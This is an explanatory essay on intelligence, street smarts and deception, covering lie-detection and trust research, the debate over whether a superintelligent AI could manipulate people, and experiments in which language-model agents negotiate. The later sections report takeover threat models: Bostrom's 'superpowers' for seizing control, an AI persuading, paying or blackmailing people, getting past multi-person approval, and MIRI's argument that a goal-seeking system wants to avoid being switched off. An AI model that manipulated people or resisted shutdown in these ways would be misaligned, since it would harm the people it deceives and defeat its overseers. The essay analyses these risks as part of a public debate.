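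In 2007 the same researchers had tested over 1,400 students on statements that some of them would rather not believe, such as one about the harm from smoking. Smokers were less inclined to accept it than non-smokers, and the gap was about as wide among the cleverest students as among the rest. The students' SAT scores varied less than the population's, which would hide part of any link between ability and this bias. But similar samples showed clear links between ability and other errors, so the narrow range of scores is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

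Myside bias also doesn't behave much like a stable trait. Toplak and Stanovich found in 2003 that students who were biased on one issue were not reliably biased on others. As with lie detection, if people don't differ consistently, there is little for IQ to predict. How strongly someone holds a particular belief matters more, and a buyer who has already pictured herself driving the hatchback home may strongly believe it is a bargain.

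### Whether clever people rationalise more

Some researchers claim that intelligence makes bias worse, because clever people are better at finding reasons for what they want to believe. David Perkins found early evidence for this in the 1980s, when he asked people to list arguments about social questions. Those with higher IQs thought of more arguments for their own side, but no more for the other side.

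The most cited experiment is by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who tested 1,111 Americans in work published in 2017. Some of them saw invented results for a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The participants saw only the four counts, without the last column. People who used the cream improved less often than people who didn't, but at a glance the cream seems to work because 223 is the largest count. Participants who were good with numbers were more likely to see that it didn't. Others saw the same counts presented as the results of banning concealed handguns in some cities. For them, numerical skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most skilled.

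Later studies cast doubt on the explanation. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with a plan registered in advance, and did not find that numerical skill widened the gap. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand point out that people's politics are correlated with what they already believe about the facts. Someone who has read several studies showing that handgun bans work has good reason to double-check one small table that suggests otherwise, and doing so isn't rationalising. Pennycook and Rand also found in 2019 that people who think more analytically are better at telling false headlines from true ones, even when the false ones favour their own party.

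The evidence that high IQ offers little protection against myside bias is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes the bias worse. Being clever is probably no disadvantage to the buyer, but she can't rely on it to correct her wishful thinking.

### Is wariness the street-smart trait?

If intelligence doesn't protect people much from being deceived, suspicion might, and many people assume it does. In *Trust and Social Intelligence*, the Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi describes asking hundreds of students about two proverbs, one warning that every stranger may be a thief and the other saying that you will never meet a devil as you walk through the world. About two thirds thought that people who believed the first were smarter.

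Yamagishi, Kikuchi and Kosugi (1999), in *Trust, Gullibility, and Social Intelligence*, argued that trusting people are less gullible than distrustful people. They measured general trust using a questionnaire with statements such as "Most people are basically honest". In some experiments, people read stories about a person who could act honestly or dishonestly, and estimated how likely the person was to be honest. With no other information, high trusters expected more honesty than low trusters did, but they lowered their estimates more sharply when they learned something unfavourable about the person. In another experiment, people talked briefly with strangers, played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and guessed who had cooperated. High trusters guessed more accurately.

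Yamagishi's explanation is that trust and skill at judging people develop together. People who can recognise a cheat run less risk in dealing with strangers, and those dealings give them more practice. Anyone without that skill is safer assuming the worst, but then misses good deals and never finds out which strangers were honest.

Carter and Weber (2010), in *Not Pollyannas*, studied how trust relates to lie detection. They first asked 46 business students which of two equally capable managers should interview job applicants who might be lying, and 85% chose the less trusting one. They then showed 29 people videos of eight job interviews, four of which contained lies. The more trusting people tended to judge the interviews more accurately (a correlation of 0.53).

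That correlation is too high to believe. With 29 people, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75. If accuracy scores on these videos were as unreliable as those in Bond and DePaulo's pooled data, even a perfect link with trust would have produced a correlation of only about 0.3. Levine, Markowitz and colleagues (2024) tested the idea again in *A Registered Conceptual Replication and Extension of Carter and Weber (2010)*. Trust predicted neither accuracy nor the tendency to believe people, according to FORRT's *Not Pollyannas*, an entry in a public record of replications. FORRT's *Catching the liar as a matter of justice* lists two replications from 2026, with 176 and 352 people, that found no link between lie detection and another proposed predictor, the belief that the world is just.

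Predicting cooperation may differ from spotting lies, and the results for it are somewhat better. In *The Association Between the Level of General Trust and the Judgment Accuracy* (2020), Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues tested 107 female students at a Japanese university, in groups of 11 to 16 who had known each other for about three months. Each student decided how much of 500 yen to give to a fund that the experimenters would double and share out equally. The students then sat around a table and judged which of the others had given at least half.

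The students were right 55% of the time, and more trusting students tended to be more accurate (r = 0.22). But before statistical adjustment, trusting students were better only at recognising people who had given generously. Trust was unrelated to success at identifying those who had not (r = -0.04), who are the people a street-smart person most needs to identify.

Hayashi and Yosano (2005), in *Trust as an adaptive strategy*, questioned the trust questionnaire used in the story experiments. Using a different one, they found that low trusters respond strongly to favourable information about a person and quickly become willing to trust that person. If so, high and low trusters each react most to information that contradicts their expectations, and neither group is the better judge.

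But trusting people do tend to be more intelligent. Sturgis et al. (2010) found that British children who scored higher on tests became more trusting adults. Popular Science's *Strong Link Established Between Trust and Intelligence* reports a similar result from a large American survey. In 2019, Olga Stavrova and Daniel Ehlebracht reported that, among about 200,000 people from 30 countries, cynical people generally did worse on tests of ability, although most people expect them to do better.

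Skill at judging others could produce this link, as Yamagishi's theory implies, but there are simpler explanations. People with higher IQs tend to have more money and live in safer places, so they may meet fewer cheats and recover more easily when they do. Distrust may also partly be a mistake about how most people behave. The truck drivers in the study by Burks and colleagues underestimated how cooperative others would be, and those with higher IQs did so less.

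Wariness can still protect someone who can't tell good cars from bad ones. If she never buys from private sellers, she will never buy a bad car from one, but she will also miss all the good cars they sell.

### Mercier's case against gullibility

In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are far less gullible than most psychologists suppose. He reasons that communication could not have evolved if it had routinely harmed listeners, so humans must have ways of filtering what they hear. People compare a claim with what they already believe, ask for reasons and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. In experiments on advice, they usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's estimate, even when moving further would make them more accurate. Mercier also reviews studies of propaganda, advertising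 and election campaigns, most of which find small effects on people who weren't already inclined to agree.

Scams can be evidence for his view. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why fraudsters who promise a share of a fortune so often say they are from Nigeria, even though such letters are well known. He answered that replying to doubters takes up the fraudster's time, and an absurd letter puts off everyone except the few who might eventually pay. This strategy only makes sense if nearly everyone else would back out before paying.

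This seems to conflict with the laboratory finding that judges believed more than half of the lies. Levine's (2014) truth-default theory offers a way to reconcile the two. People normally presume that others are honest, which serves them well because most statements are true. They become suspicious when there is a trigger, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with known facts. A letter about a Nigerian fortune has many such triggers, most of which are missing from a laboratory video.

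Mercier makes a good case that people reject most attempts to manipulate them, but rejecting many bad offers doesn't show that someone can tell good ones from bad. He also argues that people tend to reject too much, which would fit the low trusters who miss good deals. A person's losses also depend more on her worst mistake than on how often she is wrong. Greenspan points out that nearly all of Madoff's investors would have laughed at a Nigerian inheritance letter.

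### Manipulators and their marks

If victims have ordinary intelligence, the people who deceive them might be especially clever. Psychologists study habitual manipulators by measuring Machiavellianism, a personality trait that involves cynicism, emotional detachment and a willingness to exploit others. Their questionnaires include statements such as "It is wise to flatter important people". Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy make up the "dark triad" of personality traits.

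In 2013, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 48 samples and found that the average correlation between Machiavellianism and general mental ability was close to zero. They also found little support for either of two ideas about intelligence and manipulative personality traits. One, the "evil genius" view, is that intelligent people become manipulators because they are good at it. The other is that less intelligent people manipulate others to make up for what they can't achieve honestly. If a manipulator and a victim were picked at random from the population, either would be about as likely to have the higher IQ.

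Manipulators don't seem to read people better either. Carter and Weber cite a 1981 study by Florence Geis and Tae Hang Moon, in which people high in Machiavellianism lied more convincingly but were no better than others at detecting lies. They also cite a 2007 study in which Machiavellian people scored lower on emotional intelligence. These findings are about people who admit on a questionnaire that they would exploit others. Professional swindlers may be cleverer, but researchers can usually test only those who got caught.

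A deceiver can succeed without being cleverer than his victims because he has other advantages. The seller of the hatchback knows about the gearbox and the buyer doesn't. He can also tell everyone who comes to see the car the same story, improving it each time. If each buyer has only a 10% chance of believing him and 20 come, the chance that at least one believes him is 88%.

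## From human intelligence to very capable machines

Human swindlers and their victims seem to be about equally clever. Some philosophers and computer scientists ask what would happen if one party were a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the question to a wide audience in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. Nobody has yet built a system that surpasses people at everything, so much of the debate rests on evidence about people and animals.

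### Charisma and the brain

People who expect a superintelligence to be a master manipulator often argue as follows:

1. People use their brains to read, persuade and outwit each other.
2. A superintelligence would be better than people at whatever human brains do.
3. Therefore it would be better at reading, persuading and outwitting people.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has long complained that critics miss this point because they take "intelligence" to mean book smarts. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, describes the "smart one" in a Hollywood film, who may be good at chess but lacks charisma or streetwise cunning. The page argues that charisma also comes from the brain. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" to mean everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, including an orator's power to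 move a crowd.

They are right that charisma comes from the brain, but so do balance and face recognition, so this doesn't show that charisma depends on the same ability as mathematics. EVR, the accountant with frontal lobe damage, still had a high IQ when he lost his savings in a business partnership.

The argument therefore depends mostly on its second premise. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* quotes Bostrom as calling a system a superintelligence only if it thinks better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". Judging people is surely one of those domains, so the definition makes the premise true. But then nobody can call a system superintelligent without checking its social skills. It would be a mistake to call a system superintelligent because it outdoes everyone at mathematics, and then conclude that it can talk anyone into anything.

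The web developer Maciej Cegłowski complains in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), that "general intelligence" is loosely defined and can mean, among other things, human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI or the ability to model human behaviour. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a related objection to the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. According to Häggström (2021), they found that one premise concerns general intelligence while another concerns only "instrumental" intelligence, roughly skill at reaching a given goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, defends Bostrom in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It accepts that some of the terms are vague but knows of no case in which Bostrom switches between meanings.

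### Do abilities come as a package?

If the definition doesn't settle the matter, the argument needs evidence that a system better at some kinds of thinking will also be better at the others. MIRI points out that more working memory helps people with almost every demanding mental task. People can also build submarines and particle accelerators, although their ancestors never needed to and the brain has no separate module for either. Some human abilities must therefore be very general.

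Research on people suggests that mental abilities are loosely linked. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, but emotional intelligence seems to be a distinguishable ability, and people who are good at mathematics are often ordinary judges of character. The computer scientist Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, criticised Bostrom for treating intelligence as a single quantity that could grow almost without limit. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom's claims are weaker than Davis suggests.

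Bostrom's argument does not require an AI to start with every skill. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his book, reports his view that AI systems might have very different mixtures of skills. According to a reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, he even allows that a system could answer intelligence-test questions far better than any human and do "not much else". He argues that a system could use one strong skill to build others. For example, a system that was excellent at AI research might give itself social skills.

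Social manipulation is one of six "superpowers" that Bostrom thinks could help a system take control of the world. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technological research and making money. A system has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation in that area. For social manipulation, that would mean outdoing all the world's politicians, advertisers and swindlers together. A system that fell far short of this could still get the better of most people in a deal such as a used-car sale.

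It is more plausible that a system could build its missing skills than that all skills come together, but the system would still need something to learn from. Davis argues that a master manipulator would have to understand what people consider moral, because seeming completely amoral is a great disadvantage in dealing with them. Reasoning alone wouldn't supply that knowledge. He also concludes that such a system could easily be made to follow human morality. This is less convincing, since the man selling the hatchback knows that buyers value honesty and uses this knowledge to seem honest.

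### How much intelligence buys among people

Other writers use the research on people to argue that greater intelligence wouldn't help a machine much:

1. Among people, intelligence goes only weakly with social success.
2. If intelligence were a powerful means of getting one's way, the link would be strong.
3. Therefore a more intelligent machine would gain little influence from its intelligence.

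In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) argues that intelligence may not be a huge advantage. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than the people they represent, and Mensa "isn't a major force in the world". The weak correlations between IQ and reading people, and between IQ and gains in bargaining, fit her argument. Grace still considers AI's risk to human survival a reasonable concern, but doesn't see why anyone would think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

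One reply is that people are too similar in general ability for the comparison to tell us much, which is a version of range restriction. If a population of people and machines varied ten times as much in general ability as people alone do, the standard correction would turn a correlation of 0.20 among people into one of about 0.90 in the mixed population. But the correction assumes that each further step in ability brings as much social skill at higher levels as it does among people. The two sides disagree about this assumption, so the calculation shows only that a weak correlation among people is compatible with a strong one over a wider range.

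Grace anticipates this reply and doubts that people are so similar. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale. A player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent, so a player with a 2,000-point lead can expect to score about 100,000 times as much. Grace cites a rough estimate from an online forum that an amateur is between 400 and 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random. The range of human skill is therefore large even compared with the range of skill below it.

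The gap between the best and worst chess players is good evidence that people don't all perform at about the same level. But it doesn't show that they differ as much in general ability, because the best players have practised far more than the worst. If practice produces much of the gap, the example also suggests that a machine with far more practice than any human could play far better.

### Room for improvement

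A machine also needs room to improve on what people do, which Grace calls "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful child already plays it perfectly.

There seems to be a little room to improve on people's ability to spot lies from a person's manner. In 2014 Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond found that combining many cues statistically could separate lies from truths with nearly 70% accuracy, compared with 54% for ordinary judges. If the car buyer starts with a 30% suspicion about the gearbox and a 70% accurate system classifies the seller as lying, her suspicion should rise to 50%. Her own impression that the seller was lying would raise it only to 34%. She would still learn more from the mechanic than from the system. A more capable system might find better cues, but only among those the seller gives.

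In haggling, the other side's reservation value sets the limit. The baker would pay at most $8,000 for the florist's van, and if she sticks to that, skill in trading offers won't get more from her. To get $9,000, the florist would have to change the baker's mind about what the van is worth or what else she could buy. The most skilful manipulator would therefore gain most from people who are unsure of their own limits.

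In a contest there is always room to beat the opponent, but opponents can improve too. Grace points out that an advanced system should be compared with people who have AI tools, and imagines brilliant artificial prosecutors facing equally brilliant artificial defence lawyers. People without AI help are in the most danger, whereas a car buyer with an AI adviser might be hard to fool even if the seller has one too.

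### Apes, toddlers and culture

Bostrom, drawing on Yudkowsky, says the difference in intelligence between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with that between a human and a mouse. If so, we may learn little about the effects of a much larger gap by comparing people with each other. Humans dominate other species so thoroughly that greater intelligence can seem to guarantee control.

Davis accepts that the gap is large but doubts that it always brings power. Brains grew much more before humans appeared, and that growth didn't bring such power. A superintelligence might therefore be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, surely cleverer but not in control.

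Humans may also owe their power mainly to culture. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has more power because other people have spent thousands of years saving up and sharing what they learned. Bostrom's explanation is that slightly better mental faculties allowed humans to pass on culture better. But a comment in *Superintelligence 8* raises the question of why this should be credited to general intelligence rather than to improvements specific to storing and communicating information.

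Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these explanations by giving the same 16 tasks to apes and to German children aged two and a half, who were too young to have had any schooling. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward as it moved and picking a suitable tool. The social tasks included copying a solution after a demonstration, following someone's gaze and working out what an adult was trying and failing to do.

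| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| Physical tasks correct | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks correct | 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children matched the chimpanzees overall in the physical tasks, and each species was better at some of them. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead in these tasks as well as the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have special social skills that develop early and let children learn what their group knows. On this view, a child who grew up without human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

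The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the apes. A human experimenter tested all three species, and the children had a parent with them and had been using language for about a year. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins have argued that studies like this one fail to separate differences between species from differences in upbringing and testing. These problems could easily have exaggerated the social gap, but they don't explain why the children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks.

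The results are evidence against the idea that social and physical abilities are tightly linked, since one species can far outperform another on social tasks and only match it on physical ones. In 2010 the same group analysed how scores correlated within each species. Both species had a spatial factor, but chimpanzees otherwise had one general factor, while children had separate factors for physical and social tasks. However, the toddlers only had to learn from people and understand them. Nobody was trying to fool them, so we can learn little about street smarts from these results.

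If culture made humans powerful, a brilliant machine with no access to that culture might achieve as little as Alice. But AI systems can learn from a huge amount of human writing. Grace guesses that they will be better than people at extracting what humanity knows and at coordinating with each other. She adds that some knowledge may not be on the internet, and much of the tacit knowledge that Sternberg studied certainly isn't. Influence also depends on whether others employ you, pay you or listen to you, and people can refuse to do any of these things for a machine.

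Culture also limits how much one clever individual can add. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. MIRI replies that a machine needn't be a single individual. Engineers could copy a system as often as their hardware allowed, and what one copy learned could quickly spread to the others. A thousand cooperating copies would be more like an organisation, which can do many things that no individual can.

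Success in a single deal depends less on accumulated human culture than world domination does. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* points out that what makes one person powerful within a modern society differs from what makes the species powerful. The car seller has all of human culture behind him, but so does the buyer, so neither gains an advantage from it.

### Did intelligence evolve for outwitting others?

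One theory of human evolution would make it odd to contrast abstract intelligence with street smarts. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) asked why apes do well on laboratory puzzles when their lives in the wild seem undemanding. He watched gorillas for two months, and they did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but they learn to do this by imitation or trial and error and rarely need to invent anything.

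His answer was that other members of the group pose the hard problems. An animal in a complex group benefits from keeping the group together and from outmanoeuvring the others. To do that, it has to predict how they will react and plan several moves ahead, as in chess. Humphrey suggests that Robinson Crusoe's life on his island became difficult only when Man Friday arrived. If outwitting rivals leads to more offspring, each generation faces cleverer rivals than the last, so intelligence keeps rising until its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

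Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in *Machiavellian Intelligence*, a collection they edited in 1988. In one of their examples, a young baboon came across an adult female digging up a root. He screamed as if she had attacked him, his mother chased the female away, and he ate the root. This may show intelligence, but he could also have learned the trick after screaming once happened to bring him food.

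On this theory, people who are good at abstract problems are using an ability that evolved for dealing with rivals. Humphrey thought people apply social thinking even to things that can't respond, as when they try to bargain with nature through prayer and sacrifice. The theory could explain why reasoning helps a little with reading and outguessing people, but it doesn't predict how strongly this skill should correlate with IQ. If natural selection had favoured social skill strongly for long enough, everyone might have become fairly good at it.

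One rival theory is that primates became intelligent because they had to find seasonal fruit and extract food from difficult places. Herrmann and colleagues mention that primates in larger groups tend to have relatively larger brains, which favours the social theory. But in 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did. The ape results don't fit the social theory neatly either, because chimpanzees, which live in groups, did better than the largely solitary orangutans only at the physical tasks. A third theory is that larger brains do everything better, but the toddlers' results count against it. Several of these pressures probably acted together, and no study has shown that rivalry was the main one.

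If the social theory is even partly right, it should be harder for machines to beat people at manipulation than at arithmetic, because many of our ancestors may have survived by noticing when somebody was trying to cheat them, and none survived by doing long division. But that protection evolved among people who lived together and could watch each other, so it may work less well against messages from a stranger.

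### Einstein and the cat

Cegłowski's best-known objection is that cleverness can fail even against a much less intelligent opponent:

1. A cat that doesn't want to get into its carrier won't do so, however clever its owner is.
2. People might be to a superintelligence as cats are to us.
3. Therefore a superintelligence might be unable to get people to do what it wants.

In Cegłowski's first version, the owner is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed. Hawking could have studied cats for his whole career and still been unable to talk one into a carrier. Because Hawking's paralysis might make the example seem unfair, Cegłowski also imagines Einstein, who could use force but would get no help from his intelligence. He adds that if the gap between two minds is large enough, the cleverer one may be unable to think like the other. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse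 a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeats the Hawking version.

MIRI replies that people are much easier to influence than cats because people act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. Text alone is enough to persuade, hire or blackmail a person. A machine without a body could pay a stranger to put the cat in the carrier. People have also written a great deal about what they think and want, so a machine has far better material for understanding us than we have for understanding cats.

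But even a very capable machine would have little influence over some people in some situations. The cleverest argument has no effect on a seller who never hears it because he doesn't answer messages or discuss his price. Intelligence also helps less against an opponent the machine can't observe. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, a bidder who has never met her rivals can only guess from what such people usually bid, and however intelligent she is, she can't work out that one of them has just inherited money. Anyone who can refuse also has some protection. The car buyer can keep her £5,800 by going home, even if she doesn't win the argument with the seller.

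Refusal protects people only if the machine needs a particular person to agree. If any victim will do, it can keep trying new people, as the hatchback seller does with his buyers. But if it needs three particular officials to approve a payment, and has a 1% chance of persuading each, its chance of persuading all three is one in a million, assuming they decide independently. They may not, because a lie good enough to fool one could well fool the other two. Even so, an organisation can make itself more like the cat by requiring several people to agree.

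MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptable side, and notes that people have gone from hunting rats with clubs to using poison and birth control. The emus that Cegłowski cites defeated Australian soldiers with machine guns in the 1930s by scattering and avoiding battle, but in 1934 a bounty for killing emus led to more than 57,000 claims in six months. A person stubborn enough to resist a machine in a single meeting may therefore be less safe if it can try a new approach every day.

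### Why a machine may not follow the human pattern

The correlation between abstract intelligence and social judgement in people is a poor guide to how a machine will behave, partly because people and machines learn differently. Children deal with parents, rivals and bullies years before they learn algebra. A language model, an AI system that learns mainly from text, is trained on algebra and written accounts of family quarrels at the same time. It learns from far more examples of social conflict than any child does, but most of them are second-hand.

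A machine can also get much more practice than a person. MIRI gives the example of a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years, which makes 100,000 visits. Britain's National Health Service handles about that many in 3.6 hours, so a year of its data would contain roughly 50,000 years of one doctor's experience. A machine with this much practice in every field would have less need to transfer skills from one field to another, which people find difficult. But practice works best with feedback. Medical records often show whether a patient recovered, while records of car sales rarely show the lowest price the seller would have accepted.

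Unlike the car buyer, a machine may have no stake in the deal. It doesn't get tired after an hour of haggling or picture itself driving the hatchback home, so flattery and time pressure might have less effect on it. But if it pays too much, its user bears the loss. A machine could still acquire something like a stake. MIRI argues that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep operating, because it can't reach the goal once it has been switched off.

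Abilities may also rise together in people for reasons that don't apply to machines. Good health, good schools and some genes help a person with many kinds of task at once, whereas engineers can improve one skill in a machine without improving the others. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies better than any accountant but can't negotiate. The best way to find out whether a particular AI system bargains well is therefore to test it in negotiations.

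## How AI agents bargain

Researchers have run well over 100,000 negotiations between AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps, for example by making and answering offers. These experiments are a better guide to whether machines have anything like street smarts than written tests, although language models do very well on those.

### Scores on written tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests of ability emotional intelligence to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their makers have since released newer models. The six models averaged 81%, while people had averaged 56% in the studies that originally validated the tests. In 2024, Michal Kosinski had tested language models on theory of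 mind, the ability to work out what others know and want. That same year, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues had compared language models with people on how to handle social situations, in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*.

Even among people, high scorers on such tests don't clearly get better deals. A language model's score calls for more caution, because good readers do better on written tests and models learn mainly by reading. Their training text may also have included some of the questions. Judging a model therefore requires looking at its decisions as well as its test answers, as it did with EVR, the accountant with frontal lobe damage.

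### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a car purchase. Two agents had to settle ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, the allowance for the buyer's old car, model, colour, interior, warranty, servicing and accessories. For each negotiation, the researchers set at random how much each side cared about each term. They scored the deal for each side from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal).

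In some negotiations, an agent also received a list of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each row of the table.

| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
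| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, buyers did better, even though a seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior should be able to charge extra for it. The buyers' gain of 0.069 is unlikely to be due to chance. The sellers' loss of 0.044 is less certain, since the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 0.10 to a gain of 0.01. The list may not have harmed sellers, but it gave them little or no advantage.

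The agents had understood the list. The main model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, writes out its reasoning before each offer, and the researchers used another language model to extract what it inferred about the other side. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of informed buyers' inferences about the seller's main priorities were correct. Before any offers, one buyer had noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual servicing, but cared little about the down payment, so the buyer could push on that. Agents without a list also did better than chance, which is more impressive because they had no list to repeat.

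### Measuring what a concession buys

To find out why the knowledge didn't help, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. They rescaled every term to run from 0 to 1 and calculated two numbers.

The concession measure is the sum of max(0, d × Δ) over the terms that the agent's reasoning mentioned as mattering to the other side, where Δ is the change in the offer on that term, and d is +1 if the agent inferred that the other side wants more of it and -1 if less. Own gain is the average of s × Δ over the agent's own most important terms, where s is +1 if the agent wants more of the term and -1 if it wants less.

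Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a low trade-in allowance, and has inferred that the buyer wants a lower price.

| Seller's new offer | Change in price | Change in allowance | Concession | Own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the price, asks for nothing | -0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | -0.10 |
| Cuts the price, lowers the allowance | -0.2 | -0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

A shrewd seller would usually make the kind of offer in the second row. In the experiment, when an agent made a concession, its own gain was typically near zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or servicing, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded the model or interior got no more than about $1,000 extra on the price.

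The own-gain measure is somewhat unfair to the agents. It counts only changes in an agent's own offer, so it misses any favour the other side returns in its next offer. The two sides also want opposite things on price, so a seller who prioritises price automatically loses own gain by lowering it. But informed sellers did no better on the final scores either, and those scores include every returned favour.

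Both agents' instructions stressed that making a deal was important. This could have made them too willing to give way, though it doesn't explain why sellers gave way more than buyers. The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, and buyers again gained (by 0.070) when only the seller had the list. But buyers using DeepSeek-R1 were more accommodating than those using Qwen, so not all of the pattern holds for both models. Both are open models, which anyone can download, and newer models exist. The experiment doesn't show whether the strongest current models have the same weakness.

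People, too, sometimes create value that goes to the other side, as the more able developers did in Barry and Friedman's shopping-mall exercise. In the car purchase, the combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148 when both sides had the list, so the information seems to have created a little value, and the buyer got all of the gain.

### Opening prices and trade plans

Cosentino and colleagues also examined 123 negotiations over a sedan. The final price depended strongly on the first price that either side proposed, and only weakly on how much the two sides cared about price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, buying a camera. It paid an average of $445 when the seller opened at $550, $432 when the seller opened at $520, and $423 when it made the first offer itself. People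 are also prone to this effect, which is known as anchoring.

Requiring agents to plan their trades did not make their deals more efficient when Cosentino and colleagues tested it. Before every offer, each agent had to name something to give and something to ask for. In one negotiation, the buyer conceded on the down payment in return for a $7,000 allowance for the old car. The seller then offered to include accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Both proposals were reasonable swaps, but the second cancelled what the buyer had asked for in the first. Good bargaining requires a plan for several moves, including what to do if the other side refuses.

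### Do stronger models bargain better?

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models are better negotiators. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) say in *LLM Rationalis?* that they are not. In their experiment, models negotiated the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller valued it at $225,000 and the buyer at $235,000, leaving $10,000 to divide. Each of four OpenAI models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) played both sides in 100 negotiations. The median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500.

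This experiment can't settle the question. All four models are small, so their range of capability was narrow. More importantly, each model bargained only with itself. At $225,000 the buyer gains $10,000 and the seller nothing, and at $230,000 each gains $5,000, so the two copies average $5,000 either way. The price can therefore show that a model bargains less hard as a seller than as a buyer, but not that it negotiates better or worse than another model.

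Shah and colleagues have stronger evidence that these models failed to use their advantages. In another set of negotiations, they varied the instructions to change how much time pressure each side was under and how good its alternatives were. When given full details of the house and the local market, GPT-4.1-nano settled at a median of $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak, and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in both cases. A person selling in a hurry would normally expect to get less than one who could wait.

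### Avoiding bad deals and dividing good ones

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested a wider range of models in 9,840 negotiations. They took three from each of three makers:

| Level | Alibaba | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
| Middle | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-mini |
| Flagship | Qwen3-Max | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 |

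A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. The goods cost the seller $30 each to make, and the buyer could resell them for $60. Only the buyer knew whether average demand would be 80 units or 40.

When models bargained with copies of themselves, the flagship models captured 98.9% of the possible gains and the weakest models 91.0%. In 19.2% of cases, the weakest models accepted contracts on which one side should expect to lose money, compared with 0.6% for the middle models and none for the flagships. Every agent had instructions to reject such contracts.

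In about four fifths of the loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than the expected revenue. A weak model might make this mistake by assuming that every unit will sell. Suppose average demand is 40 and the buyer agrees to pay $2,300 for 40 units. Selling all of them would bring in $2,400, a profit of $100, but some go unsold when demand is low. If demand follows a normal distribution with the standard deviation of 10 that Liang and Xu used, the buyer will sell about 36 units on average and take in about $2,160, a loss of $140.

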